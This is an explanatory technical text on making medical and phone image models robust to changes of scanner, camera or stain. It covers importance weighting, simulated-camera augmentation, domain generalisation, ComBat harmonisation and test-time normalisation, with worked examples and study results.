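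The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of the training. On combinations of these held-out scanners and stains, the original models picked out the same tissue on another scanner from 256 candidates in 75% to 98% of cases, and the fine-tuned models did so in at least 99%. For matching across stains, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 56–83% to 88–93%. Matching across stains may be harder than matching across scanners, but the differently stained images also come from neighbouring slices, which contain slightly different cells. The test used the same tissue locations as the training, so it shows that the models can handle new scanners and stains, but not whether they can handle new tissue.

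Filiot and colleagues had already reported similar gains from fine-tuning ten foundation models. Five models appear in both papers, and the table compares their average scores on PathoROB's index.

| Foundation model | Original | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
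| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Different teams obtained these figures, and SPECTRA's researchers wrote their own training program, so the agreement is more than one group repeating its own result. But the papers are only partly independent, because they share the five models and most of their benchmarks, and SPECTRA trained on a version of PLISM's tiles that an earlier project led by Filiot released. The SPECTRA paper notes that Filiot and colleagues had not published their training method as of September 2026, so nobody can check how similar the two methods are. SPECTRA's researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which makes their scores on it somewhat optimistic.

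Paired scans may not be essential. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strongly altered images to train a similar small addition to a foundation model, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterwards.

### What fine-tuning costs

Both papers mostly found that making features less sensitive to scanners also made them more useful, although the training could have had the opposite effect, for instance by removing a colour difference that matters for a diagnosis. Filiot and colleagues tested their models on 63 tasks with whole slides, such as predicting mutations or survival. The average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and it rose for each of the ten models. SPECTRA raised the average AUC on 38 similar tasks by 0.9 to 3.8 points, depending on the model. This may be because a small classifier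 has less irrelevant variation to fit once the scanner's traces are weaker.

With SPECTRA, calibration got worse for four of the seven models. Accuracy also fell on one set of tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, in 20 of 21 comparisons, with an average drop of 5.0 points in those 20. Each tissue source code in TCGA belongs to one hospital and one cancer type, so a model that recognises the source can guess the cancer. The fine-tuned models may have lost this shortcut, in which case the lower score would be closer to their real ability, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue. The SPECTRA paper does not establish which explanation is correct, but testing the models on cancers from hospitals outside TCGA could help to distinguish them.

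## Reweighting and widening the training data

Developers can prepare a model for pictures from other devices by changing its training data before release. If the training set already contains some pictures from those devices, developers can give them more weight during training. Otherwise, they have to collect or simulate some.

### Weighting the pictures already collected

The importance weight of an input is the ratio of its probability density in deployment to its density in training:

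w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

Multiplying each training loss by this ratio turns an average over the training distribution into an average over the deployment distribution. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the derivation. For a model f with loss L, the expected weighted loss in training is

∫∫ [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] L(y, f(x)) p(y|x) p_train(x) dx dy

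The two copies of p_train(x) cancel, which leaves the expected loss in deployment:

∫∫ L(y, f(x)) p(y|x) p_deploy(x) dx dy

Reweighting works only if p(y|x) is the same in training and deployment, because the formula uses a single p(y|x) for both. The training support must also cover the deployment support, because the ratio p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) is undefined where p_train(x) is 0 and p_deploy(x) is not.

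Suppose a training set has 900 pictures from phone A and 100 from phone B, and that 90% of the pictures in deployment come from B. Each phone takes the same kinds of pictures in both settings. A picture from A then has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and a picture from B has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If a model gets 10% of A's pictures wrong and 40% of B's, its ordinary error rate on the training mix is 13%. The weighted error rate is

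0.9 × 0.11 × 10% + 0.1 × 9 × 40% = 37%

which is the error rate to expect in deployment.

The weighted average is less precise because 100 pictures now determine most of it. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / 8,111, or about 123. If the loss varies equally on both phones, the weighted average is as uncertain as an ordinary average over 123 pictures. The 100 pictures from B would count as 100 on their own, so the 900 from A add the equivalent of only 23. If the training set had only 10 pictures from B and the deployment mix were 99% B, the effective sample size would be about 10.

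If the training set has no pictures from phone C, there are none to reweight. If 30% of the deployment pictures come from C and lie outside the training support, the correct weights for the training pictures average 0.7 instead of 1, and the weighted loss leaves out the loss on C's pictures. A program that estimates weights will still produce them for such data. It might give high weights to dark pictures from A because C's pictures are dark, but the model would never train on a picture with C's noise or colours.

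### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows the two densities for real photographs. Developers could estimate each one and divide, but small errors in a low training density would produce large errors in the weight. Sugiyama and colleagues avoid this by estimating the ratio directly. Their method, KLIEP, looks for a function ŵ that makes ŵ(x) p_train(x) as close as possible to p_deploy(x), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

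∫ p_deploy(x) log [p_deploy(x) / (ŵ(x) p_train(x))] dx

Only ŵ can change here, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log ŵ(x) over the deployment pictures. KLIEP also requires ŵ to average 1 over the training pictures, because otherwise raising every weight would always improve the result. In the phone example, with weight a for phone A and b for phone B, it maximises

0.1 ln a + 0.9 ln b, subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1

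The solution is a = 0.11 and b = 9, the correct weights. The method needs pictures from deployment but no labels for them.

Kimura and Hino describe several alternatives. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared difference between the estimated and true ratios. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that give the training images the same average features as the deployment images. All these estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart. One response is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between them, estimate the ratio for each step and multiply the results.

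Developers can also train a classifier to tell deployment pictures from training pictures. If it gives a picture the probability p of coming from deployment, Bayes' rule gives the weight

w(x) = [p / (1 − p)] × (n_train / n_deploy)

where n_train and n_deploy are the numbers of pictures in the two sets. With 1,000 pictures in each, 900 of the 1,000 pictures from phone B come from deployment. A correct classifier therefore gives a picture from B a probability of 0.9, and the weight is 9.

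This method fails when the classifier distinguishes training pictures from deployment pictures too accurately. Nearly all the training pictures then get weights close to 0, and the few that it misclassifies as deployment pictures get the largest weights. Small errors in probabilities near 1 also change the weights greatly, since a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives a weight of 999. Zech and colleagues' network, which identified a chest X-ray's hospital in over 99.9% of cases, would be useless for this purpose.

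### Many small changes

A new camera usually changes many features of a picture at once, so reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in training, and its mean shifts by 0.3 in deployment. Weighting for this shift reduces the effective sample size by 9%. If 100 independent features each shift by 0.3, the reductions multiply, and 100,000 pictures have an effective sample size of about 12. This happens even if the weights are known exactly and none of the features is related to the label.

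Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, try to avoid paying for irrelevant shifts. They first train a network to compress each input into a few features that retain the information about the label. They then use a classifier to estimate the weights from these features, and fit the final model with those weights. In the best case, their upper bound on the model's excess loss shrinks with the number of examples n in proportion to

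n^(−β/(2β + d))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and β measures how smooth the relevant functions are. If β is 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many examples with 10 features, but 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion times as many, with 100. A bound of this kind does not predict the error of any particular network, but it shows why weighting in the original pixels is hopeless. In the researchers' own tests on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants.

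The theory requires the compressed features to keep everything relevant to the label and to have the same relation to the label in both settings. A change of scanner can break this condition. Training on scanner A's labels does not push a network to keep device traces in its features. Once the network drops them, the same features correspond to different risks on scanners A and B, and reweighting cannot correct that. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and include a term for it in their bound.

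Developers can limit the loss of effective sample size by making the weights less extreme. Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights for phones A and B become 0.33 and 3, and the effective sample size rises from 123 to 360. However, the two phones then contribute equally to the average, so it describes a deployment mix of 50% each instead of 10% and 90%. Relative weights, another remedy that Kimura and Hino describe, divide by a mixture of both densities:

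w(x) = p_deploy(x) / [(1 − λ) p_train(x) + λ p_deploy(x)]

These weights cannot exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, which again gives the two phones equal influence. Both methods introduce some bias to make the result more stable.

### When a model needs no weights

A model does not need weights if it is correctly specified, meaning that its family of candidate functions includes the true relation. Shimodaira showed this for very large samples, but compared only different ways of weighting. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result for finite samples. Under certain conditions, no method that relies on the labelled training data can beat ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting by more than a constant factor.

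Weighting can do harm. Suppose, for example, that y equals βx plus random noise, and we estimate β from 900 examples with x = 1 and 100 with x = 3. In deployment the proportions are reversed, so the weights are again 0.11 and 9. Both the ordinary and the weighted estimate are right on average, but the variance of the weighted estimate is 1.95 times as large. Weighting here reduces precision about as much as throwing away half of the examples.

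Ge and colleagues' bound on the excess loss in deployment is proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices in training and deployment, which measure how much a typical example there reveals about each of the model's parameters. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The bound is large when predictions in deployment depend on parameters about which the training data reveal little. It does not require the supports to overlap, because a model with the right form can extrapolate, as the parabola did from inputs between 0 and 1 to x = 2.

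Ge and colleagues argue that the result is increasingly relevant because modern models are flexible enough to be close to correctly specified. Modern models are that flexible, but the theorem has other requirements. Its basic version assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, whereas a large network can fit the same images with many different weight settings. Its bound also uses the inverse of I_S, which does not exist if the training data contain no information about some parameter. Images from scanner A alone contain no information about the weight on a device trace that is always 0 in those images, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network trained only on them.

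Ge and colleagues show that ordinary fitting can fail when the model is misspecified, as in the earlier example of a straight line approximating a curve. They also show that, in this setting, weighted fitting is the best possible method in certain worst cases, provided the weights are bounded.

### Why weights lose their effect in deep networks

Deep networks can often fit every training example, so training doesn't have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter in that case. They trained a network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog photographs from CIFAR-10 and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this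 effect had disappeared.

The networks trained without regularisation (any penalty or constraint to limit overfitting) all reached 80–85% accuracy on the test pictures, however the training data were weighted. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a picture's label. Agreement was 78% among networks with the same weighting but different random seeds, so the weighting seemed to matter no more than the seed. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers combined nine seeds for each weighting before calculating the 82%.

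The effect also disappeared in a language model, but only after more than 100 passes through the data, and developers normally stop after three or four. Removing some pictures of one class from the training set, however, changed the predictions permanently, and giving the remaining pictures of that class more weight did not reverse the change.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theoretical explanation, and Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the loss function. For an example that the network already classifies correctly by a margin m, the usual cross-entropy loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. With a weight w it becomes

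w e⁻ᵐ = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once the network separates the training data, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the network's scores, which also increases the margins. When the margins reach 1,000, a difference of 5.5 hardly matters.

For example, let the training data have one negative example at x = 0 and one positive example at x = 4, and give the positive one a weight of 9. If the score rises with slope a, the best boundary between the classes is at

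x = 2 − ln 9 / (2a)

The boundary is at 0.90 for a slope of 1, 1.89 for a slope of 10 and 1.99 for a slope of 100. Training keeps increasing the slope, so the boundary approaches 2, halfway between the examples, for any weight. In general, a linear classifier trained this way approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights.

This also explains why some kinds of regularisation helped in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, limits the slope and so preserves part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the slope, and it did not help. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, restored some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. They point out that the strength of the L2 penalty determines how much the importance weights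 count, but developers cannot use the theory of importance weighting to choose that strength.

Wang and colleagues instead propose a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/mᵅ for large margins. With α = 1, the best boundary in the example is at x = 1 for every slope, so the weight of 9 keeps its effect. In their neural network experiments, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

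Neither set of experiments tested a change of camera. Byrd and Lipton set their weights by class, and Wang and colleagues used one dataset with a different balance of classes and another in which some groups of people were rare. The theory for linear classifiers does cover weights that depend on the input. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found little difference in accuracy in three covariate-shift tests, but this evidence is weak because, according to the paper, its data may have been unsuitable.

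If a network can fit all its pictures from phones A and B, giving B's pictures more weight does not add information about B the way more pictures from B would. Weights can still help developers evaluate a network, because the calculation that turned 13% into 37% does not depend on how the network was trained. Importance-weighted cross-validation uses such weighted error estimates to choose between models. It needs held-out pictures from both phones, and the effective sample size is still small. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments in which various weighted estimates consistently underestimated the error.

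### Pictures from more devices

Adding devices to the training set widens its support, but a large number of pictures can still represent very few devices. Ten thousand photographs from three phones show only three colour filters and three tone curves. Suppose the phones in use vary in some property, such as how strongly they sharpen, and that developers collect pictures from k phones chosen at random. A further random phone is equally likely to take any rank among the k + 1, and it lies outside the range of the others if it ranks first or last. The probability of this is

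2 / (k + 1)

With nine phones in the training set, a new phone has a 20% chance of falling outside their range in any one property. If phones differ in ten independent properties, the chance of falling outside the range in at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. New models also tend to differ from old ones in a consistent direction, which raises both chances.

Images slightly outside the training range do not necessarily cause errors. Kim and colleagues' shared model sometimes did better on an old phone when they left that phone out of training. Networks trained on images from several slide scanners, however, still did worst on one of those scanners. Adding devices makes the training data more likely to cover the images a model receives in use, but it does not guarantee equal accuracy on every device.

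Cidon and colleagues tested how many pictures from a second phone a developer needs. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on their Galaxy S10 photographs and paired each one, x, with a companion picture, x′. The loss was

L₀(x) + α Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ is the usual classification loss. Lₛ measures how differently the network responds to the two pictures, either in its internal features or in its predicted probabilities, and α sets the weight of Lₛ. The table shows the resulting instability between the Galaxy and the iPhone.

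| Companion picture | Comparing features | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| iPhone photo of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of ten iPhone photos per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Galaxy photo with simulated distortion | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Galaxy photo with random pixel noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |

Using ten iPhone photographs for each of the five classes worked nearly as well as using a complete set. Randomly changing the hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality came close without any iPhone photographs. Accuracy also rose slightly.

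Cidon and colleagues report a 75% overall reduction in instability, apparently comparing 3.91% with the 14–17% they had measured across five phones before any fine-tuning. The best version had 46% less instability than ordinary fine-tuning on the Galaxy photographs. The researchers tested only the two phones involved in the training, so the results do not show how the network would respond to a third.

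### Random white balance and tone

Kim and colleagues found that their models depended most on white balance and the tone curve, so their training method, HeteroSwitch, varies these two steps at random. It multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate random numbers and raises each brightness value to a random power γ. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a γ of 0.7 changes a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.62, and a γ of 1.3 changes it to 0.41.

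Kim and colleagues combine this with weight averaging. During training on each phone, the program averages the network's weights after every small batch of pictures, which tends to make the resulting model less sensitive to changes in the input. The "switch" determines which phones use these techniques. If the shared model's loss on a phone's pictures is already lower than its recent average, the program alters those pictures. Otherwise it leaves them unaltered, since their look is still new to the model.

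The next table compares the method with ordinary federated averaging and three methods that change the training objective or the updates. The phones took part in proportion to their market shares.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst phone | Average accuracy | Variance between phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 61.17% | 64.01% | 8.63 |
| Random white balance and tone | 63.83% | 66.81% | 2.58 |
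| The same with weight averaging | 64.50% | 66.29% | 2.74 |
| HeteroSwitch | 64.71% | 67.38% | 1.77 |
| q-FedAvg | 59.38% | 64.95% | 5.40 |
| FedProx | 61.50% | 65.16% | 8.43 |
| Scaffold | 57.50% | 66.18% | 7.53 |

The random changes to colour and tone account for 2.66 of the 3.54 points that HeteroSwitch gained on the worst phone. The variance between phones also fell by about 80%.

The gain was much smaller on FLAIR, a dataset of ordinary users' photographs from over a thousand types of device. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, rose only from 47.72% to 47.80%, and its variance between devices fell by 6.3%. Accuracy rose by 24.4%, probably a relative figure, on a version of CIFAR-100 with ten imaginary devices that differed only in contrast, brightness, saturation and hue. The simulated changes closely resembled the differences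 between these devices. FLAIR's devices differ in many other ways, and their owners photograph different things, which changing the white balance can't correct.

### A camera model inside the training program

Random changes to a finished picture can produce images that no camera would take. Oala and colleagues therefore start from raw sensor readings and simulate an image signal processor, from removing the black level to applying the tone curve. Their program combines three demosaicing algorithms, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods to turn each raw reading into twelve pictures of the same subject.

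Oala and colleagues trained networks on each of the twelve versions and tested each network on all twelve. One task was to classify white blood cells in microscope images, and the other was to mark the cars in drone photographs. When the processing changed, average accuracy on the cells fell from 82% to 80%. On the cars, the area where the marked and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, fell from 0.71 to 0.65.

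They then tested the networks on common simulated corruptions of finished pictures, at medium strength. Accuracy on the cells fell to 55% and the score for the cars to 0.49, losses about thirteen and four times as large as those under changed processing. They chose the strength, though, and milder corruptions would have caused smaller losses. The two tests also favoured different networks, which is more informative than the size of the losses. None of the three best training versions for the cells under changed processing was among the three best under corruptions, and only one was for the cars. Many of the networks had similar scores, so chance may also have affected these rankings.

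Oala and colleagues also made the simulated camera differentiable. This means that the program can calculate how a small change to any camera setting would alter the network's loss, by tracing the effect from the loss back through the network and the processing steps. Developers can use this to search for settings that would harm a network most. The search changes the camera settings θ to minimise

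λ ‖V − V_θ‖² − L(V_θ, Y)

where V are the original pictures, V_θ are the pictures with the changed settings and L is the network's loss. A large λ keeps the pictures close to the originals. Since all pictures share the same settings, the result describes a camera that could exist, whereas most attacks on image networks find a separate disturbance for each picture.

Changes to the black level and the noise removal harmed the cell classifier most. At one value of λ, a change in blur altered the images almost twice as much as a change in the black level but reduced accuracy less, so the visible size of a change was a poor guide to its effect on accuracy.

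The same calculation can adjust the camera to help the network. When the researchers trained the processing settings together with the cell classifier, its accuracy was up to 25 points higher during the first half of training than with fixed settings. The car task did not show this benefit. Such training adapts a camera to one task but does not prepare the network for other cameras.

The simulation leaves out differences in lenses and sensors. It also needs raw data, which many archives do not keep.

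### When the simulated range contains the real change

The two-scanner example can show when random changes help. Suppose each image from scanner A also contains a patch of background with a brightness of 50. Healthy patients have an average score of 100 and diseased patients 130, as before. Scanner B adds 20 to everything, including the background. If r is the brightness of the background and x is the score, the log-odds of disease on both scanners are

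0.3 (x − r − 65)

A model trained only on images from A can't learn this rule, because r never changes. If developers add a random number to all the values in each training image, r varies and the model has to learn to subtract it. The rule then works on scanner B, even though the developers have never seen an image from it.

If scanner B instead multiplies every value by 1.2, the background becomes 60, and the averages become 120 for healthy patients and 156 for diseased ones. The specificity of the rule learned with random additions would fall from 93% to 66%, because the simulation never changed the contrast. A linear model that has learned to subtract the background will still subtract it when the addition is larger than any in training, but a real network may not. Developers therefore need to simulate the right kinds of change over a wide enough range.

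A wider range of random changes is not always better, because each change must leave the correct label intact and some remove the evidence for it. If sharp edges indicate a harmless cyst, random blurring teaches a network to rely less on them. Enough simulated noise can hide a small tumour, and the network is then trained to predict a label that the image no longer supports. Labels based on what annotators see may also no longer fit the changed image. Radiologists might have drawn a different outline on the blurred image, but the training program reuses the outline from the original.

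### Synthetic brain scans

SynthSeg, which Benjamin Billot and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes random variation much further. The network labels the structures in a brain scan and can learn without real scans. Its training starts from maps that name the structure at each point of a brain. A program bends a map at random, fills each structure with a random brightness, adds noise and uneven brightness, and reduces the resolution by a random amount. The network learns to recover the bent map from the resulting image.

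In these images, grey matter can be brighter or darker than white matter, and the contrast between them can be one that no scanner produces. The network therefore cannot rely on a structure's brightness and has to use its shape, position and borders. This suits MRI, where pixel values have no standard scale. Billot and colleagues tested the network on 5,000 scans covering six types of imaging, including CT, and ten resolutions, and reported that it generalised better than both ordinary supervised networks and methods that adapt a network to new scans.

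The approach works because the map determines what the image shows, so every synthetic image has an exact label. For many diagnoses, nobody has a comparable method. A program that generated X-rays with and without pneumonia would need a model of how the disease looks, and a network trained on its images would learn any mistakes in that model. SynthSeg's training also covers only the anatomy in its maps. If a patient has a large tumour and none of the maps contains one, randomizing the contrast does not make up for the missing anatomy.

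### Special objectives and plain training

Another group of methods keeps the pictures as they are and changes what training minimises. Researchers call the aim domain generalisation, and they treat each device or source of pictures as a domain. For example, risk extrapolation, the method in the *REx* paper from 2020, adds a penalty for unequal losses between domains:

average loss + β × variance of the losses

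Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 on phone A and 0.4 on phone B, and another has 0.35 on both. Plain training selects the first, because its average loss is only 0.30. With β = 10, the first model's penalised loss is 0.40 and the second's is still 0.35, so training selects the second. The penalty is used in the hope that a model that works equally well on the known phones relies on features that will also work on a new one.

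Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared domain generalisation methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite. They used the same networks and amount of tuning for every method on seven datasets. Carefully tuned plain training, which pools the domains and minimises the average loss, did as well as the best specialised methods. They also insisted that each method include a way to choose its settings without looking at the test domain, because developers do not have labelled pictures from the new device. DomainBed's ranking of methods is now mainly of historical interest. Its domains include drawings, rotated digits and wildlife cameras in different places, so it never measured the effect of changing only the camera.

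Later comparisons closer to real devices gave broadly similar results. Neda Zamanitajeddin and colleagues (2024) tested 30 algorithms on three pathology tasks and found that self-supervised pre-training and random changes to the stain consistently did best. In Kim and colleagues' table, q-FedAvg and Scaffold did worse than ordinary averaging on the worst phone, and FedProx gained only 0.33 points, while random changes to white balance and tone gained 2.66. q-FedAvg, Scaffold and FedProx address differences between users in general, so this comparison did not test the strongest objectives for new cameras.

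The results are weak partly because a network that fits all its training pictures has a loss close to 0 on every phone. The variance of the losses is then also close to 0, so the penalty has almost nothing left to reduce. Importance weights lose their effect for the same reason. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an objective aimed at the worst-performing group needed regularisation to work as intended. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the argument to methods that keep changing the weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means plain training.

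A training objective also cannot supply information that the training pictures lack. If no phone in the training set sharpens its pictures, equal losses across the phones are little evidence of how the network will respond to sharpening. Randomly altering the pictures adds this information, but only for the kinds of changes the developers chose. Pairs of scans of the same tissue, like those used to fine-tune pathology models, add it from real devices.

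### Whether pre-training has already seen the new device

In Baek and colleagues' tests, networks with large-scale pre-training performed better under changed camera settings. They may have learned features that work on unfamiliar pictures, or they may already have trained on pictures much like those in the test. A collection of several hundred million web photographs must include pictures from a great many cameras, so pictures from a new phone may lie well inside the training support of a network trained on it.

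CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, impressed researchers with its robustness on sketches, artworks and other unusual pictures. But those tests were designed for networks trained on ImageNet, which contains mostly ordinary photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP did well mainly because its training pictures closely resembled the test pictures. They removed pictures from LAION, a large public collection of web images, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's are, then trained CLIP from scratch on what was left. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches to the test pictures could not explain most of its success.

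A year later, some of the same researchers reached a less favourable conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). This time they removed whole styles from the training data, training CLIP separately on natural photographs and on renditions such as drawings and paintings. They found that much of CLIP's earlier success on renditions depended on having renditions in the training data. They called the apparent generalisation of networks trained on web-scale data an illusion.

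The two results are compatible. Removing the nearest matches to a test sketch still leaves many other sketches from which a network can learn what sketches look like, while removing all sketches takes them out of the training distribution's support. The network apparently benefits greatly from training on the same kind of picture as the test image, even if none of the training pictures is nearly identical to it.

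Neither experiment removed a type of camera. A direct test would remove every photograph taken with one manufacturer's cameras, retrain the model, and compare its accuracy on photographs from that manufacturer's phones before and after. Images from different manufacturers' cameras differ far less than photographs and drawings do, so the loss of accuracy might be small. Web photographs prepare a model better for phone images than for images from hospital devices, since few of them show raw X-ray detector readings or stained tissue. DinoBloom-L's results on blood cells suggest that even pre-training on a device's images may not be enough.

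## Adjusting a deployed model to a new device

A hospital with a new scanner may wait months for enough confirmed diagnoses to retrain a model, but it can collect unlabelled images within days. Several methods use these images to adapt a deployed model. They change the input image, the network, the output score, or the camera settings.

Most of these methods make some average of the new images match the same average of the old ones. This works well if only the device has changed. If the patients have changed too, the correction also removes part of the real difference between the two groups of patients.

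### Removing a scanner's offset and scale

Harmonisation alters images, or measurements taken from them, so that those from different devices are comparable. Many brain-imaging researchers use a statistical method called ComBat, which, as *Site effects how-to and when* explains, comes from gene-expression research. ComBat usually works on measurements, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex in each region. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* gives its model of one measurement y on scanner i, which in simplified notation is

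y = α + xβ + γᵢ + δᵢe

Here α is a baseline, x holds facts about the person such as age and sex, and β gives the effects of those facts. The scanner contributes an offset γᵢ and a scale δᵢ, and e is the remaining variation between people. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates the harmonised value

y* = (y − α − xβ − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + xβ

Suppose the expected thickness for a person's age and sex is 2.5 mm, and the scanner adds 0.2 mm and doubles the variation. A measurement of 2.9 mm is 0.2 mm above the 2.7 mm expected on this scanner. Halving that difference and adding the result to 2.5 mm gives a harmonised value of 2.6 mm.

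With few people per scanner, the estimated offsets are noisy, so ComBat pulls the offset for each measurement towards the scanner's average offset over all measurements. For example, suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 and 25 people have been scanned on the new machine. The estimated offset then has a standard error of 2. If the scanner's true offsets vary between measurements with a standard deviation of 2, ComBat moves the estimate halfway to the average.

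*ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) reports that ComBat works well on fairly large groups with a balanced mix of ages and sexes, if the groups' age ranges overlap. It works less well when age affects the measurement differently in the two groups, because the formula uses the same age coefficient, β, for everyone. The team that first applied ComBat to diffusion MRI, which traces the movement of water through brain tissue, recommended at least 20 people per site.

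### When the scanner and the disease go together

ComBat can fail badly if one scanner has mostly patients and another mostly healthy people. In the earlier example of two scanners, scanner B adds 20 to every score, and diseased patients score 30 points higher than healthy ones. If scanner A had only healthy volunteers and scanner B only patients, the averages would be 100 and 150, and it would be impossible to tell from the data how much of the 50-point difference came from the scanner. If ComBat weren't given the diagnoses, it would remove nearly all of the difference, including the 30 points due to the disease.

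*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) warns that later analyses of such data may find little or nothing. Researchers often respond by adding the diagnosis to the covariates x, so that ComBat preserves its effect. This helps if each scanner has images of both patients and controls, but if one scanner has only patients, no formula can separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the scanner.

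Adding the diagnosis to the formula also causes problems for a model that is supposed to predict it. Suppose δᵢ is 2 and the disease raises a measurement by 30. If two people have the same measurement but only one is ill, their harmonised values differ by 15, because only half of the 30 cancels out. The harmonised values therefore contain information about the diagnosis that a classifier is being tested on. They also can't be calculated for a new patient, whose diagnosis is still unknown.

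Scanning the same people on both machines avoids the problem, because their health is the same in both sets of scans. The review *Image harmonization* calls these designs prospective, because researchers have to plan the repeated scans before collecting the data. It classifies ComBat as retrospective.

### Harmonising whole images

Neural networks can harmonise the image itself. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) describes DIST-CLIP, a network that splits a brain MRI scan into a map of the anatomy and a code for the scan's contrast. It can then combine the anatomy from one scan with the contrast of another.

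The researchers tested the network on repeat scans of volunteers who had travelled between sites. A classifier identified the site with 79% accuracy from the original scans and 42% from the harmonised ones. The average error in estimating a volunteer's age from the scan rose only slightly, from 8.80 to 8.89 years. The network therefore removed many traces of the site while keeping the visible signs of age.

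The benefit for diagnosis is less certain. Avci and colleagues trained classifiers for Alzheimer's disease on scans from Siemens machines and tested them on scans from GE machines. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 60% with the original scans and 65% with the anatomy maps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A harmonisation network may itself have to process images unlike its training data. DIST-CLIP was trained on clinical scans, while two rival networks, HACA3 and TUMSyn, were trained on the research dataset OASIS-3. To check whether the networks preserved anatomy, Avci and colleagues compared outlines of brain structures in harmonised and real scans. On 14 people from OASIS-3, all three networks had Dice scores between 0.88 and 0.90. On 20 people from the clinical data, DIST-CLIP scored 0.78, HACA3 0.70 and TUMSyn 0.38. In another test,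 harmonising scans with HACA3 or TUMSyn sometimes made a segmentation network much worse at outlining damaged white matter. A hospital that puts a harmonisation network in front of its diagnostic model therefore has to test both on images from the new scanner.

### Re-estimating the averages inside the network

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature x:

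z = a (x − m) / s + b

During training, m and s are the feature's average and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and the network learns a and b. The layer also keeps a running record of m and s, and an ordinary network uses these training values after release.

Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a new camera adds 3 to it. Normalizing with these training values now gives (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 for an average picture instead of 0. If developers recalculate the mean from unlabeled pictures taken with the new camera, it becomes 8 and the result is 0 again. Recalculating the standard deviation from the same unlabeled pictures removes a change of scale.

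This makes the same kind of correction as ComBat, but at many points inside the network. A normalisation layer placed before a ReLU can remove a shift before the ReLU makes it uneven. In pathology, that unevenness was the problem with correcting features after the network had computed them.

Groups led by Zachary Nado and Steffen Schneider studied the method in 2020. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 simulated corruptions at five strengths. They recalculated the averages on each batch of 200 pictures. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on average, and from 56.5% to 79.6% at the greatest strength. The gain was 26 points for noise but only 5 for simulated weather such as snow and fog.

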